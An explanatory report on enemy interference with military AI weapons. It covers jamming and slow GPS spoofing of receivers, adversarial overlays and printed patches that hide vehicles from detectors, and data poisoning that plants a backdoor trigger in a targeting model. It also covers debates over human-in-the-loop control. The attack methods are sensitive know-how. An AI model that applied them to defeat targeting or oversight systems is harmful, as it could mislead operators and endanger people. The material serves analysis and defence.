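# Fear of enemy spoofing, hacking and data poisoning as a reason militaries limit AI autonomy

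## Autonomy, human control and the ways an enemy can interfere

Armed forces are handing machines more of the work of finding, choosing and striking targets. One objection from within the armed forces is that an enemy will try to make the machines fail. The enemy can jam a weapon's radio signals, send it false ones, disguise objects to fool its cameras, break into its software or corrupt its training data. Many officers give this as a reason to keep people in control of weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI). Others argue that the same threat is a reason for more autonomy, because the radio link between the person and the weapon is itself easy to attack and the weapon should be able to work without it.

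This worry is narrower than the moral and legal case against "killer robots". Someone could share it without objecting in principle to a machine that selects its own targets. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Scharre (2016) sets law and ethics aside and asks only whether such weapons would be safe for the side that uses them. The question has become more pressing since. On 30 September 2026 the US Defense Secretary announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

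### One drone, from signal to strike

For example, a crew might fly a small drone with an explosive warhead from a ground station thirty kilometres away. An onboard receiver computes the drone's position from timing signals sent by navigation satellites. A camera films the ground, and its pictures go to the operator's screen by radio and directly to a computer on the drone. The computer runs a machine-learning model, a program that learned its behaviour from examples rather than following rules a programmer wrote. The model draws boxes around objects and gives each a label, such as "tank", and a confidence score. The operator picks a box, and the approval travels back by radio. Onboard software then steers the drone to the target in the last part of its flight, a step engineers call terminal guidance.

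*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) counts the munition, launching platform, sensors, targeting process and communications links as one weapon system, even when they are on different vehicles. An enemy can therefore interfere with the system at many points.

An enemy can interfere with a satellite navigation receiver because the signals reaching it are faint and a transmitter on the ground can overpower them. Plain noise prevents the receiver from computing its position, while a convincing imitation of the satellite signal causes it to compute the wrong position.

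An enemy can deceive a camera system by changing the scene in front of the lens. Smoke can hide a vehicle, and an inflatable tank is meant to fool both people and machines that see the image. A subtler method, the adversarial example, exploits a weakness in a machine-learning model. It is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the model misreads it. For example, a pattern painted on a truck's roof might lead the model to label the truck as a bus, though a person would still see a truck.

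The radio link carries pictures down to the operator and commands back up, and an enemy can attack both. Jamming the link with noise cuts the operator off. More seriously, an intruder who gets past the encryption can send commands in the operator's place or put false pictures on the operator's screen.

Other attacks take place long before the flight. Data poisoning means corrupting the training data so that the model learns an error the attacker wants. The error may be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a chosen trigger activates. For example, a model could label tanks correctly in every test and then miss any tank that carries a certain marking. In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker goes through the companies that make the drone's chips, write its software, label its pictures or supply a ready-made model, and tampers with their work before the military receives it.

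The two families of attack differ in timing and reach. A jammer works during the fight, has to be near it, and affects whatever is in range. Data poisoning happens earlier, when the model is trained, and the flaw it creates is in every copy the military deploys. When one flaw makes every copy of a system fail in the same way, engineers call it a common-mode failure.

The standard US reference on attacks against machine-learning models is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. For models that classify or predict, it covers evasion (usually with adversarial examples), poisoning, and privacy attacks, which extract information about the model or its data. According to an OECD summary, the taxonomy also sorts attackers by what they want to damage, what access they have and how much they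 know about the learning process. The attacker's knowledge matters for weapons because an enemy who recovers an intact drone may get a copy of the model to practise on.

Scharre adds what he calls behavioural hacking, in which an enemy exploits a machine's predictable behaviour without needing access to it or a false signal. If the drone always turns for home when its link drops, an enemy who has seen this happen a few times knows that cutting the link will send it home.

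### Removing information and replacing it

Jamming covers a radio signal with noise so that the receiver loses it. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. The two create different problems for weapon designers, though news reports often conflate them.

A jammed receiver can usually detect that it has lost its signal, so designers can decide in advance what the weapon should do, such as circle, climb, fly home or carry on by other means. Scharre divides the possible rules for a drone that loses contact with its operator into three types. A "fail-safe" drone strikes only targets that a person has already authorised and does not use lethal force to defend itself. A "fail-dangerous" drone follows the same rule for attack but may use limited force in self-defence. A "fail-deadly" drone may also attack targets that no person has authorised.

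Spoofing triggers none of these rules because the weapon detects no fault. The false position looks valid, or the false command carries the right code. To catch the deception, a person or system has to compare the false information with a source the enemy has not tampered with, such as a second sensor, a map, or someone who knows that the convoy on the screen left friendly lines an hour ago.

Hacking here means getting into a computer without permission and changing what it does. An intruder can either shut the link down or send false information through it.

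Jamming does the most harm to a remotely controlled weapon because it cuts the weapon off from its operator. Spoofing seems most dangerous for a weapon that acts alone, since no person is there to question the data. Militaries disagree about autonomy largely because they differ on which of the two they expect to face more often and which they would rather face.

### Who decides, and when

Scharre and Horowitz define autonomy, in its simplest form, as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. They warn against treating it as a single scale, because the degree of human supervision, the machine's complexity and the task it performs are separate matters. A land mine, for example, is a very simple machine that operates without supervision.

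The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), whose definitions much of the debate borrows, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. A specific target group could be a particular formation of tanks, but not "any tank of this model". The definitions don't mention machine learning, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out in 2022. A weapon that only navigates by itself is not autonomous under these definitions, but the Israeli Harpy, a decades-old drone with ordinary software, is. It can circle for up to nine hours, wait for a radar emission that matches its onboard library,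 and attack the source.

Delegation here means giving a machine a decision that a person used to make. Writers usually describe how much a military has delegated by saying whether a person is in, on or out of the decision "loop". These terms only roughly match the Pentagon's categories.

| Arrangement | Nearest US category | What the drone does when its model reports a tank |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous | Waits. It cannot act until a person approves. |
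| Human on the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | Attacks by itself, while a person watches and can stop it. |
| Human out of the loop | Autonomous, without supervision | Attacks by itself, and no person can step in. |

The match is loosest in the first row. The directive classifies some "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous because an operator selects the target before launch, but it may be impossible to recall the missile afterward. The operator's earlier judgment does not protect against an enemy who deceives the missile's seeker in flight.

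The categories also depend on how a military uses a weapon, not only on what the weapon can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. A change of orders or settings could move such a drone down the table without any new engineering.

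The same article gives an example of how events can make the distinction unclear. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The directive does not make clear whether the original approval lets the drones hunt for the tanks one by one. If jamming has cut the link, the brigade cannot tell the drones whether to continue.

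DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the image of a loop is no longer useful because it suited simple, linear systems and the newer ones are too complex for it. The criticism applies here, since "in the loop" means only that a person approves something, whatever that person can see and even if an enemy has chosen it. The terms are still worth keeping because they describe who can stop the weapon, and the argument about interference depends on that.

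### The argument for keeping a person in control

The argument for keeping a person in control is that an enemy can deceive machines, and a person would notice the deception or at least limit the damage.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Testing helps, but according to Defense One (2015), testers can harden a system only against risks they know about, and an enemy is looking for the others. The second premise contains two claims that need to be considered separately.

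Scharre writes that people have "some inherent resiliency against hacking" because they can refuse an instruction that makes no sense. A soldier who hears a radio order to attack friendly forces will suspect a trick, and one who receives the coordinates of their own base as a target will suspect an error. A machine without the soldier's wider knowledge carries out either instruction.

The other claim is that human control limits the damage, which requires less of the person. Scharre measures the danger of a system by how harmful its task is and how long it can go wrong before someone corrects it. Suppose a launcher sends out forty autonomous drones, one every twenty seconds, and all of them run a model that labels friendly trucks as enemy ones. If a supervisor takes two minutes to realise this, about six drones will attack friendly trucks. Without a supervisor, all forty will. If an operator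 must approve each strike, the number could fall to one, even if the operator is fooled the first time, but only if news of the first strike arrives before the operator approves the second.

Defense One called people in this role "human circuit breakers", after the rules that halt stock trading when prices plunge. The argument is still in use. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues on operational, risk-management grounds that Congress should set a legal minimum of human involvement. US policy has no such general rule, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the supposed human-in-the-loop requirement a myth.

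Human control is vulnerable because of the information the operator relies on. In the drone example, the operator sees the drone's pictures with the model's boxes drawn on them, so an inflatable tank that fools the model also looks like a tank to the operator. Operators are also subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. Scharre concedes that an operator who trusts the machine too readily is in the loop "in name only".

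### The argument for needing the person less

The rival argument is that a weapon that must wait for approval by radio is useless when the approval cannot reach it, and an enemy who knows this will jam the link. Scharre prefers to keep people involved, but he says jamming may push militaries towards fully autonomous weapons, or towards supervised ones that become fully autonomous when the link fails.

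A communications link that lets an operator stop a weapon remotely may also let an intruder give it commands. When Scharre wrote, most supervised autonomous weapons in service defended ships, bases and vehicles with people on board. Those people had wired connections to the weapon and could disable it by hand. An operator thirty kilometres away can stop the weapon only through software, and an enemy hack that makes it misbehave could also block the command to stop.

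Cutting the link on purpose, as some people propose, goes too far as a security measure. Scharre argues that it closes only one route, because malicious software can still get in when technicians connect the weapon for maintenance. It also does nothing about a poisoned model. Capable militaries can instead keep a limited link by using radios that resist jamming but have less range and bandwidth, and they might put the operator in a vehicle close behind the drones.

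The two arguments also conflict less than they seem to. If a person selects a target and the drone then loses its link, terminal guidance can finish the attack. This addresses most of the worry about jamming while a person still chooses the target. The arguments do conflict when the drone has lost its link and encounters a target that nobody has approved.

### What evidence would separate them

The case for human control needs evidence that operators catch manipulated data more often than the machine's own checks do, using the screens and the few seconds they have in practice. If they don't, the claim that people are better at noticing manipulation fails. The claim that human control limits the damage could still hold, but it would depend on how quickly operators learn the results of their strikes.

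The case for more autonomy depends on how often communication links fail, for how long, and whether they fail before or after a person has picked the target. If links often fail in the last few seconds of flight, that supports terminal guidance and little more. The case for letting the machine select the target would be much stronger if links failed for the whole flight.

The severity of failures matters as well as their number. A jammed drone that goes home has only failed its mission, while a deceived one may have killed its owner's soldiers, and if the flaw is in the model, the next drone will repeat the mistake. A military could reasonably accept many failed missions to avoid one such deception, unless those failures are causing it to lose the war.

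It is harder to establish whether either argument changes what militaries do. A military may keep people in control because of the law, or because the technology does not work well enough yet, and mention hacking as a further reason, so officers' statements alone are weak evidence. Better evidence would be a programme that was stopped or narrowed after a finding about spoofing, or weapons that gained autonomy soonest on the fronts where jamming was heaviest.

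## How GPS and sensor spoofing works and what it did to military trust

In 2023 Ukraine stopped using a US artillery shell that steers by GPS, the American satellite navigation system, after Russian jamming ruined its accuracy. Whether this is evidence about autonomy depends on what failed and how Ukraine and other countries responded.

### From signal delay to position

A navigation satellite broadcasts a repeating code along with the time of transmission. The receiver records when the code arrives and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, so the signal takes roughly 67 milliseconds to arrive from directly overhead. An error of 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) in the delay makes the distance wrong by about 30 metres.

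The receiver's own clock is cheap and can easily be off by more than that. What it measures is therefore:

measured range = true distance + (speed of light × clock error)

The clock error is the same for every satellite at a given moment. That leaves four unknowns, three for position and one for the clock, which is why a receiver normally needs at least four satellites, as Argo, Nardin and colleagues (2026), in *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices*, set out. (GNSS, for global navigation satellite system, covers GPS and its foreign counterparts.)

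If an attacker delays all the signals by 100 nanoseconds, every range the receiver measures grows by 30 metres. A clock error would lengthen all the ranges equally, but a change of position would not, because moving away from a satellite in the east brings the receiver closer to one in the west. The receiver therefore corrects its clock by 100 nanoseconds and computes the same position as before. To shift the computed position 30 metres east, the attacker has to make the signal from a satellite low in the east arrive about 100 nanoseconds early and the signal from one low in the west arrive about 100 nanoseconds late, without changing the timing of the signal from the satellite overhead.

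This also explains why some ship-tracking maps show many ships at the same false position. When a single transmitter sends out a set of false signals, they all travel the same extra distance to reach a given ship. The extra delay changes only the receiver's estimate of its clock error, so every receiver that locks on computes the same false position, wherever the ship is. To protect an area, an attacker can therefore mislead all the receivers in it with one broadcast, but steering one particular drone is much harder.

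The satellite signals are fainter than the receiver's own electronic noise, and the receiver can find them only by searching for a code it already knows. The civil code is public, and Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace* pointed out that the civil signal has no authentication. Anyone with suitable radio equipment can generate a matching signal, even by accident. At a navigation conference in Portland in 2017, according to Argo and colleagues, someone failed to shut down a signal simulator properly, and phones within about ten metres began to show the wrong date or time.

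### Dragging a receiver off slowly

A crude attack makes the position jump, which software can easily flag. A careful attacker moves it gradually. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, described the method their laboratory at the University of Texas built:

1. The spoofing device tracks the real signals and produces copies that line up with them, to within a few metres, at the target's antenna. It transmits these too faintly for the target to pick up.
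2. It raises the power until the copies are slightly stronger than the originals. The receiver follows the strongest match to each code, so it now follows the copies.
3. It slides the timing of the copies away from the originals, and the computed position moves with them.

The team considered a receiver fully captured once each false signal had moved 2 microseconds (about 600 metres of range) from the real one or was ten times as powerful. They reported that the method worked on every civil receiver they tried.

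The main check against GPS spoofing uses inertial sensors, which are accelerometers and gyroscopes that measure the vehicle's own motion without any outside signal. If the satellite position drifts north while the accelerometers register no push to the north, something is wrong. But inertial sensors drift too. An accelerometer with a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the position off by half a metre after ten seconds, 18 metres after a minute and 450 metres after five minutes. The alarm has to tolerate discrepancies of that size to avoid going off constantly, so an attacker who shifts the position slowly can stay within the tolerance. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) notes that spoofing which mimics natural GPS drift can escape monitors that rely on a fixed threshold. Many navigation systems also use the satellite position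 to correct the inertial sensors, so a slow enough attack can corrupt the inertial position estimate too.

Clements, Yoder and Humphreys (2022) describe a more sensitive check in *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles*. It compares the radio wave itself with the inertial sensors' prediction, to within millimetres. When a car hits a bump, its antenna rises a few centimetres. This movement shows up in both the accelerometer readings and the real satellite signal, but an attacker can't predict the bump and so can't include it in the false signal. The test adds up the disagreement over two seconds and raises an alarm if the total exceeds the largest value from a recorded drive through Austin with no spoofing.

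The subtlest attack tested moved the car's computed position by only half a metre in ten seconds. The test detected it within one second with an industrial-grade sensor and within two seconds with a consumer-grade one. The older methods cited in the paper were far slower. One took 15 seconds to detect a drift of 5 metres per second, by which time the position would be 75 metres off, enough for a small warhead to miss, and another took three minutes.

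The result is encouraging but narrow. The team altered recorded measurements in software and didn't broadcast anything. The method also needs a second receiver that the attacker hasn't touched. The low alarm threshold worked only on fairly open streets. Among tall buildings, reflected signals cause large disagreements even without an attack, so the threshold had to be higher, and the subtlest attack would have passed as reflections even with the better sensor.

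Detecting spoofing doesn't restore the true position, but it lets the weapon treat the signal as lost, so the attack is no worse than jamming.

An attacker can also jam the real signals before sending false ones. Argo and colleagues describe two studies by one team that tried to spoof smartphones. In the first, three phones mostly resisted a false position 144 kilometres away. In the second, the team tested 18 phones, used a false position only 12 kilometres away and jammed the real signals first. Many more phones reported the false location, but because the team made all three changes at once, the result doesn't show how much the jamming contributed.

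### Two drones, one of them disputed

In December 2011 Iran captured a US RQ-170 surveillance drone with only minor damage. An Iranian engineer claimed in an interview that Iran had cut off its operators' control by jamming their link to the drone. According to him, the drone then switched to an autopilot that flew home by GPS, and Iran sent it false coordinates so that it landed in Iran.

The evidence is weak, consisting of an intact drone and a claim by the side that benefited from it. Shepard and colleagues called the Iranian account "highly questionable" because the drone should have been using the encrypted military signal, which is extremely hard to fake. They noted some experts' suggestion that the drone might have been programmed to fall back on civil GPS when it lost the military signal, but nobody has shown publicly that it was. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’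 Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* also treated the capture as unproven, and presented the laboratory's own test as the first unequivocal demonstration that such a hijacking is feasible.

The evidence for that test is much better. On 19 June 2012, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, the Texas team flew a Hornet Mini, a helicopter drone about five feet long, and ordered it to hover about 60 feet up. Their transmitter, on a hilltop 620 metres away, captured the drone's GPS receiver and introduced a false upward velocity. The autopilot corrected for a climb that wasn't happening and flew the drone down towards the ground. The drone took its height directly from an altimeter, but its software also used GPS velocity to predict the height, so the false signal could still mislead it.

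The test's findings are limited. The team says the drone was exactly as sold, while Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) describes the target as "an unprotected UAV in ideal conditions". The attackers also had to know the drone's true position to within metres in real time. Shepard and colleagues concluded that it is easy to make a drone crash this way but hard to control it precisely. That is still a problem for weapons, because an enemy who only wants a weapon to miss doesn't need precise control.

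### Guided weapons in Ukraine

Excalibur is a 155 mm artillery shell that uses GPS to correct its course, so that gun crews need fewer shells to hit a target. In May 2024, two US newspapers reported on confidential Ukrainian assessments of its performance in combat. The New York Times report, which The Japan Times (2024) reprinted, described shells that performed well at first and then lost accuracy as Russian forces adapted. According to Kyiv Post, the data covered nearly 3,000 shells fired on three fronts between December 2022 and August 2023, and the hit rate started at 55 percent. The Washington Post's report, reprinted in the Sun Journal, put the rate below 10 percent by the time Ukraine abandoned the shell. That drop raised the average number of shells needed for each hit from about two to more than ten.

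This is fairly strong evidence, though the public has it second-hand. The sample is large, the assessments come from the army that was firing, and two newspapers reported the same decline. The evidence is weaker on the cause. TURDEF, a defence news site, says the assessment relied on direct visual observation and pointed to Russian GPS jamming. But an observer who sees a shell miss can't tell whether its receiver lost the signal or accepted a false one, and Kyiv Post allowed for either.

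Other weapons were less affected. The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM) is a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one. According to *Jamming JDAM*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, Russian jamming was putting the bomb's accuracy at risk but not stopping it from working.

### The Baltic and the Gulf, 2025 and 2026

Most recent reports come from civilian ships and aircraft. They show how widespread the interference is, but they say less about weapons.

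In the Baltic, Sweden recorded twenty times as many incidents in its airspace in 2025 as in 2023, with a peak of 248 in June 2025, according to figures given to The Times of London and cited in Dnes.bg's *Как руската електронна война принуждава корабите да се откажат от GPS?*. Dagens PS's *Rekordmånga GPS-störningar i Östersjön* (2026) reported that a monitoring station on the Danish island of Bornholm had logged 30 cases of jamming and spoofing by August 2026, against 16 in all of 2025. Several German naval vessels briefly lost GPS during an exercise in the Gulf of Gdańsk in April 2025, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Królewiec zgłusza sygnał GPS na wschodnim Bałtyku*, which also draws on The Times.

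The same investigation traced much of the interference to a mobile jammer near St Petersburg and a large fixed system in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. An Estonian researcher told ERR News that Russia's main aim is to protect its own sites from drones (*GPS interference across the Baltic region is eroding satellite navigation reliability*). So the Baltic incidents may largely be a side effect of air defence.

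Single incidents are harder to attribute. After strong interference around Stockholm on 21–22 November 2026, a Danish naval officer pointed mainly to Russia, while an analyst suspected a ship sailing with its tracker off (Katola, 2026, *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*). The Swedish Transport Agency saw no sign of a natural cause but declined to name a country without evidence (InternetUA, 2026, *У Балтійському регіоні зафіксували масштабні збої GPS*).

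GPS interference around Iran began with the war. It disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships on 28 February 2026, the first day of US and Israeli strikes, according to a count by the shipping intelligence firm Windward cited in Hunt's CNN report *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (2026). Navigation screens showed ships at airports and at a nuclear power plant. Lloyd's List Intelligence counted 655 affected vessels up to 3 March, so the totals depend heavily on who counts and how. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (The National, 2026) reports that an expert told a UK parliamentary hearing that 970 ships a day were still being jammed in the Strait of Hormuz in June.

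Several firms tracked the disruption, so there is little doubt that it happened, but it is less clear who caused it. The National names Iran as the main instigator, but The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* says the United Arab Emirates and Qatar may have contributed. A RUSI associate quoted in Ta Nea's *Παρεμβολές GPS* (2026) thought US forces were probably jamming as well, to protect their bases and ships from drones and guided weapons. A military that relies on GPS may therefore lose it to its own side's jamming.

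### Radar and ship-identification signals

An enemy can also deceive other radio sensors, such as radar. A radar measures distance by timing an echo, and because the pulse travels out and back, each microsecond corresponds to 150 metres. An aircraft can record the pulse and send back a copy stronger than the echo. If it then delays each copy slightly more than the last, the radar tracks a target that appears to fall behind the real aircraft, much as in the slow attack on a GPS receiver. An enemy could deceive a radar-homing drone such as the Harpy more simply, by setting up a cheap transmitter that imitates one of its target radars.

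Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and both can be false. In March 2026, AIS tracks near the UAE coast showed ships sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. Schuler (2026), in *Electronic Fog of War*, reported that analysts identified the tracks as false by comparing them with the ships' headings and other movements. In November, an Iranian tanker with no track record signalled that it had sailed past a US blockade, a voyage that gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) treated as unlikely. A targeting system that accepted AIS data without checking it would have recorded a ship that may not have existed.

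### How militaries and their suppliers responded

Encryption is the most direct defense against spoofing. An enemy without the key can't generate the military code, so they can't produce a convincing false signal from scratch. But encryption doesn't make the signal stronger, so the enemy can still jam it, and a weapon that then falls back on civil GPS loses the protection. The experts' theory about the RQ-170 supposed that this had happened. Civil users have fewer defenses. In testimony to Congress, Humphreys (2012, *Taking It to the House*) asked for a digital signature on a civil signal and for spoof-resistant navigation on civilian drones heavier than 18 pounds.

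Better antennas help against jamming. RUSI describes receivers that detect the direction of a jamming signal and block signals from that direction, while still receiving satellites elsewhere in the sky. The receiver needs signals from at least four satellites. Several jammers in different directions can block too much of the sky, and the defender of a valuable target can afford several. Raytheon UK says demand for anti-jamming equipment is rising, though it has a commercial interest because it makes an anti-jam unit the size of an ice hockey puck.

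The other approach is to navigate without satellites. Inertial sensors can carry a weapon through a short gap, and a camera can correct their drift by matching the ground below with stored images. Inside GNSS reported two autonomous flights, each an hour long, by a small drone that had no satellite measurements. The drone combined inertial sensors, radio ranging, a barometer and an infrared camera that matched the ground to a map. These two flights show that the approach can work, but not how it performs over snow, in fog or against an enemy trying to defeat it. An enemy could also jam the radio signals used for ranging.

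### More human control, or less trust in GPS

All of these measures reduce the weapon's dependence on GPS, but none transfers a decision from the weapon to a person. When the hit rate of its Excalibur shells collapsed, Ukraine stopped firing them and, according to TURDEF, asked the Pentagon to upgrade the guidance. Adding an operator was hardly an option, since nobody can steer an Excalibur after it leaves the gun. The case is good evidence that interference can destroy an army's trust in a weapon, but it provides almost no evidence about whether officers want a person to approve strikes.

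The clearest examples of people taking over come from merchant shipping. A cargo captain told Danish radio that he lost GPS for a full day between Gdańsk and Gotland in July 2026, so the autopilot stopped working and the crew steered by hand with a magnetic compass. Authorities have told crews in the Gulf to rely more on radar and on what they can see. This works because a ship moves slowly and has people on board who can see out. Armies still train soldiers with map and compass, but when a parliamentary committee asked Major General Paul Tedman, a former head of UK Space Command, whether fighting that way would be efficient and effective, he said no and told them that about 3,000 systems in an army brigade rely on space.

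Spoofing is harder for a drone's remote operator to notice than for a ship's captain. If the drone's receiver computes a false position, the operator's map shows it too, and only the camera picture might reveal the error. Even people on board may miss a slow drift, as the Texas laboratory found when it spoofed a yacht in 2013. At White Sands, the team had a safety pilot ready to take over, but afterwards it recommended automatic detection and a way to keep flying without GPS for civilian drones.

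*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* suggests flight-control policies that adjust a drone's level of autonomy when the system detects possible spoofing, but does not settle whether the drone should then have more autonomy or less. Militaries may already have such rules, for example an order that operators must confirm a target by camera whenever GPS is unreliable. They would have good reason to keep these rules secret, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that no such rules exist.

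## How machine vision is fooled and how far defences help

A drone can fly without GPS by matching the ground below to a stored map, and it can strike without a radio link by steering itself in the last seconds. Both methods depend on a camera and a machine-learning model. The more a military relies on them to get around jamming, the more it matters whether an enemy can fool the model.

### How small changes add up to a wrong label

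Training software adjusts a model's internal numbers, its weights, to shrink a measure of its error on the training examples. Engineers call this measure the loss and write it J. An attacker can run the same calculation the other way round, leaving the weights alone and changing the picture so that the loss grows. The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2015:

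x' = x + ε·sign(∇J)

Here x is the original picture, a list of pixel brightnesses between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and x' is the altered one. The gradient ∇J has one entry per pixel, showing how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. Every pixel becomes brighter or darker by the same small amount ε, whichever raises the loss.

A toy model classifies a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the 10,000 results, and reports a tank if the total is above zero. If a picture of a tank scores +2, the usual conversion formula gives an 88 percent probability of a tank. An attacker then changes each pixel's brightness by ε = 0.03, which is hard to see, in the direction that lowers the score. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003, but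 all 10,000 together lower it by 3. The score falls to −1 and the probability of a tank to 27 percent, so the model reports no tank.

Random noise of the same strength would leave the score almost unchanged, because some pixels would raise it and others would lower it. The typical shift would be 0.0003 × √10,000 = 0.03, a hundredth of the shift the attacker achieved.

A real model is more complicated than a weighted sum, but it behaves roughly like one when the picture changes very little. Attackers therefore usually change the picture in many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and trimming back any pixel whose value has moved more than ε from the original.

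### A faint overlay that hides tanks

TNO, the Dutch research organisation, has tried this on military vehicles. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) used public videos of seven military vehicles, including a T-72 tank, and two civilian ones driving in circles, filmed from 1 to 4.5 kilometres away. They trained YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, to find the vehicles, then computed a single faint pattern to lay over every frame. The pattern changed no pixel by more than 8/255, about 3 percent of the range from black to white.

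The team measured performance by average precision, which combines how many of the real objects a detector finds with how many of its reports are correct. A perfect detector scores 100 percent. In daytime infrared video, a pattern computed only from vehicles at 1,500 metres cut the average score at the other distances from 55 to 7 percent. The abstract gives a median reduction of more than 95 percent across distances, but the detailed results give about 90. A second pattern, computed from only two of the vehicles, cut the score on the other seven from 62 to 2 percent. The same test in visible light cut the score from 70 to 19 percent. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, as in the toy example.

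This attack requires a full copy of the model to compute the pattern and access to the camera or its video stream to insert it, so painting the pattern on a tank would not work. Van Lier and colleagues suggest that a thief, an insider or someone with captured hardware could get the model, and that an intruder could insert the pattern during maintenance or a software update. They consider the chance of success generally low. An intruder with that much access could also replay old footage. The overlay's advantage is that an operator watching the same video would probably see nothing odd, though the team thinks a trained operator might.

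### Printed patches

A patch attack gives up on subtlety. The attacker can change the pixels as much as they like, but only in a small area, and the pattern has to keep working when somebody prints it and a camera films it from an unknown angle. To compute one, the software pastes the patch into many pictures at random sizes, rotations and brightnesses, and adjusts it to reduce

L = (highest objectness score) + δ·NPS + γ·TV

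The objectness score is the detector's confidence that a box contains any object. NPS penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce, and TV penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which a distant camera would blur. The constants δ and γ set the weights of these two penalties.

In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues from TNO, the Dutch defence ministry and several universities pasted adversarial patches onto aircraft in overhead photographs. A patch covering 1 percent of the box around each plane cut the detector's average precision to 37.8 percent, while a patch of random noise the same size left it at 94.0 percent. A patch with four times the area cut it to 5.6 percent, but noise of that size alone cut it to 52.3 percent. Patches beside the plane worked much less well, leaving precision at 83.3 percent, against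 99.0 percent for noise. Each patch took about 30 hours to compute on one consumer graphics card, so cost would be unlikely to deter an attacker. The team had not tested a printed patch on a real plane.

Du, Chen and colleagues in Adelaide tested printed patches outdoors for *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021). They put a patch the size of a large poster on car roofs, or laid three printed strips, each 3.2 metres long, on the ground around a car. They filmed a street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. In one example, the strips cut a car's objectness score from 0.914 to 0.288, below the team's threshold of 0.5, so the car no longer counted as detected.

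*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reprints the averages, which are less dramatic. In the street, cars with a roof patch kept between 20 and 34 percent of their normal score. In the car park, a car in the shade kept 21 percent, but one in the sun kept 75 percent. If the car in the sun normally scored about 0.9, as other cars there did, it would still have scored nearly 0.7, and the detector would have found it.

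Woo and Lee also ran digital tests, which show how much a simulation can mislead. Strips around the car cut the objectness score by 86 percent in these tests, compared with 73 percent for roof patches, but printed strips did worse than printed roof patches in the same street. A random pattern on the roof lowered the detector's average precision from 56 to 20 percent, and the optimised patch lowered it to 6 percent. Much of the drop seems to come from covering the roof with something unfamiliar, so a patterned tarpaulin designed without machine learning might have some of the same effect.

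### Camouflage, decoys and the direction of the error

Camouflage nets and decoys are much older than machine vision, and an enemy can use them without knowing anything about the model. Nets hide an object from people as well as machines, but Adhikari and colleagues point out that large objects such as aircraft are hard to cover quickly and that their outline may still show. Decoys don't depend on a flaw in the model, because an inflatable tank is shaped like a real one and a model that has learned that shape well will report a tank.

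Some officers want to exploit these weaknesses as well as guard against them. Strom (2021), a US Marine major, notes in his thesis, *Negative, suppression is VOID*, that troops under attack normally fire at the enemy to make them take cover. He argues that this won't work on machines because they feel no fear, and that the United States should invest in deceiving enemy machines instead.

Nearly all the experiments so far try to hide objects from detection software. This matters more to the argument about human control than the success rates do. Missing an enemy tank is less dangerous than detecting one that isn't there, and an operator who approves each strike does little to prevent such misses. In the system that Adhikari and colleagues describe, software searches the drone footage and passes only its detections to a person, so the operator never sees a plane that the software misses.

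Officers most fear the opposite error, in which the model labels a friendly vehicle as an enemy. In AFCEA's *Adversarial Machine Learning Poses a New Threat to National Security*, Elie Alhajjar of the US Army Cyber Institute describes a hypothetical autonomous weapon making this error, but none of the experiments above tried to cause it. An operator's approval would help more here, because the false target would at least appear on the screen. A decoy falls between these errors in severity, since it wastes a weapon but kills someone only if people are near it.

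### What the enemy has to know

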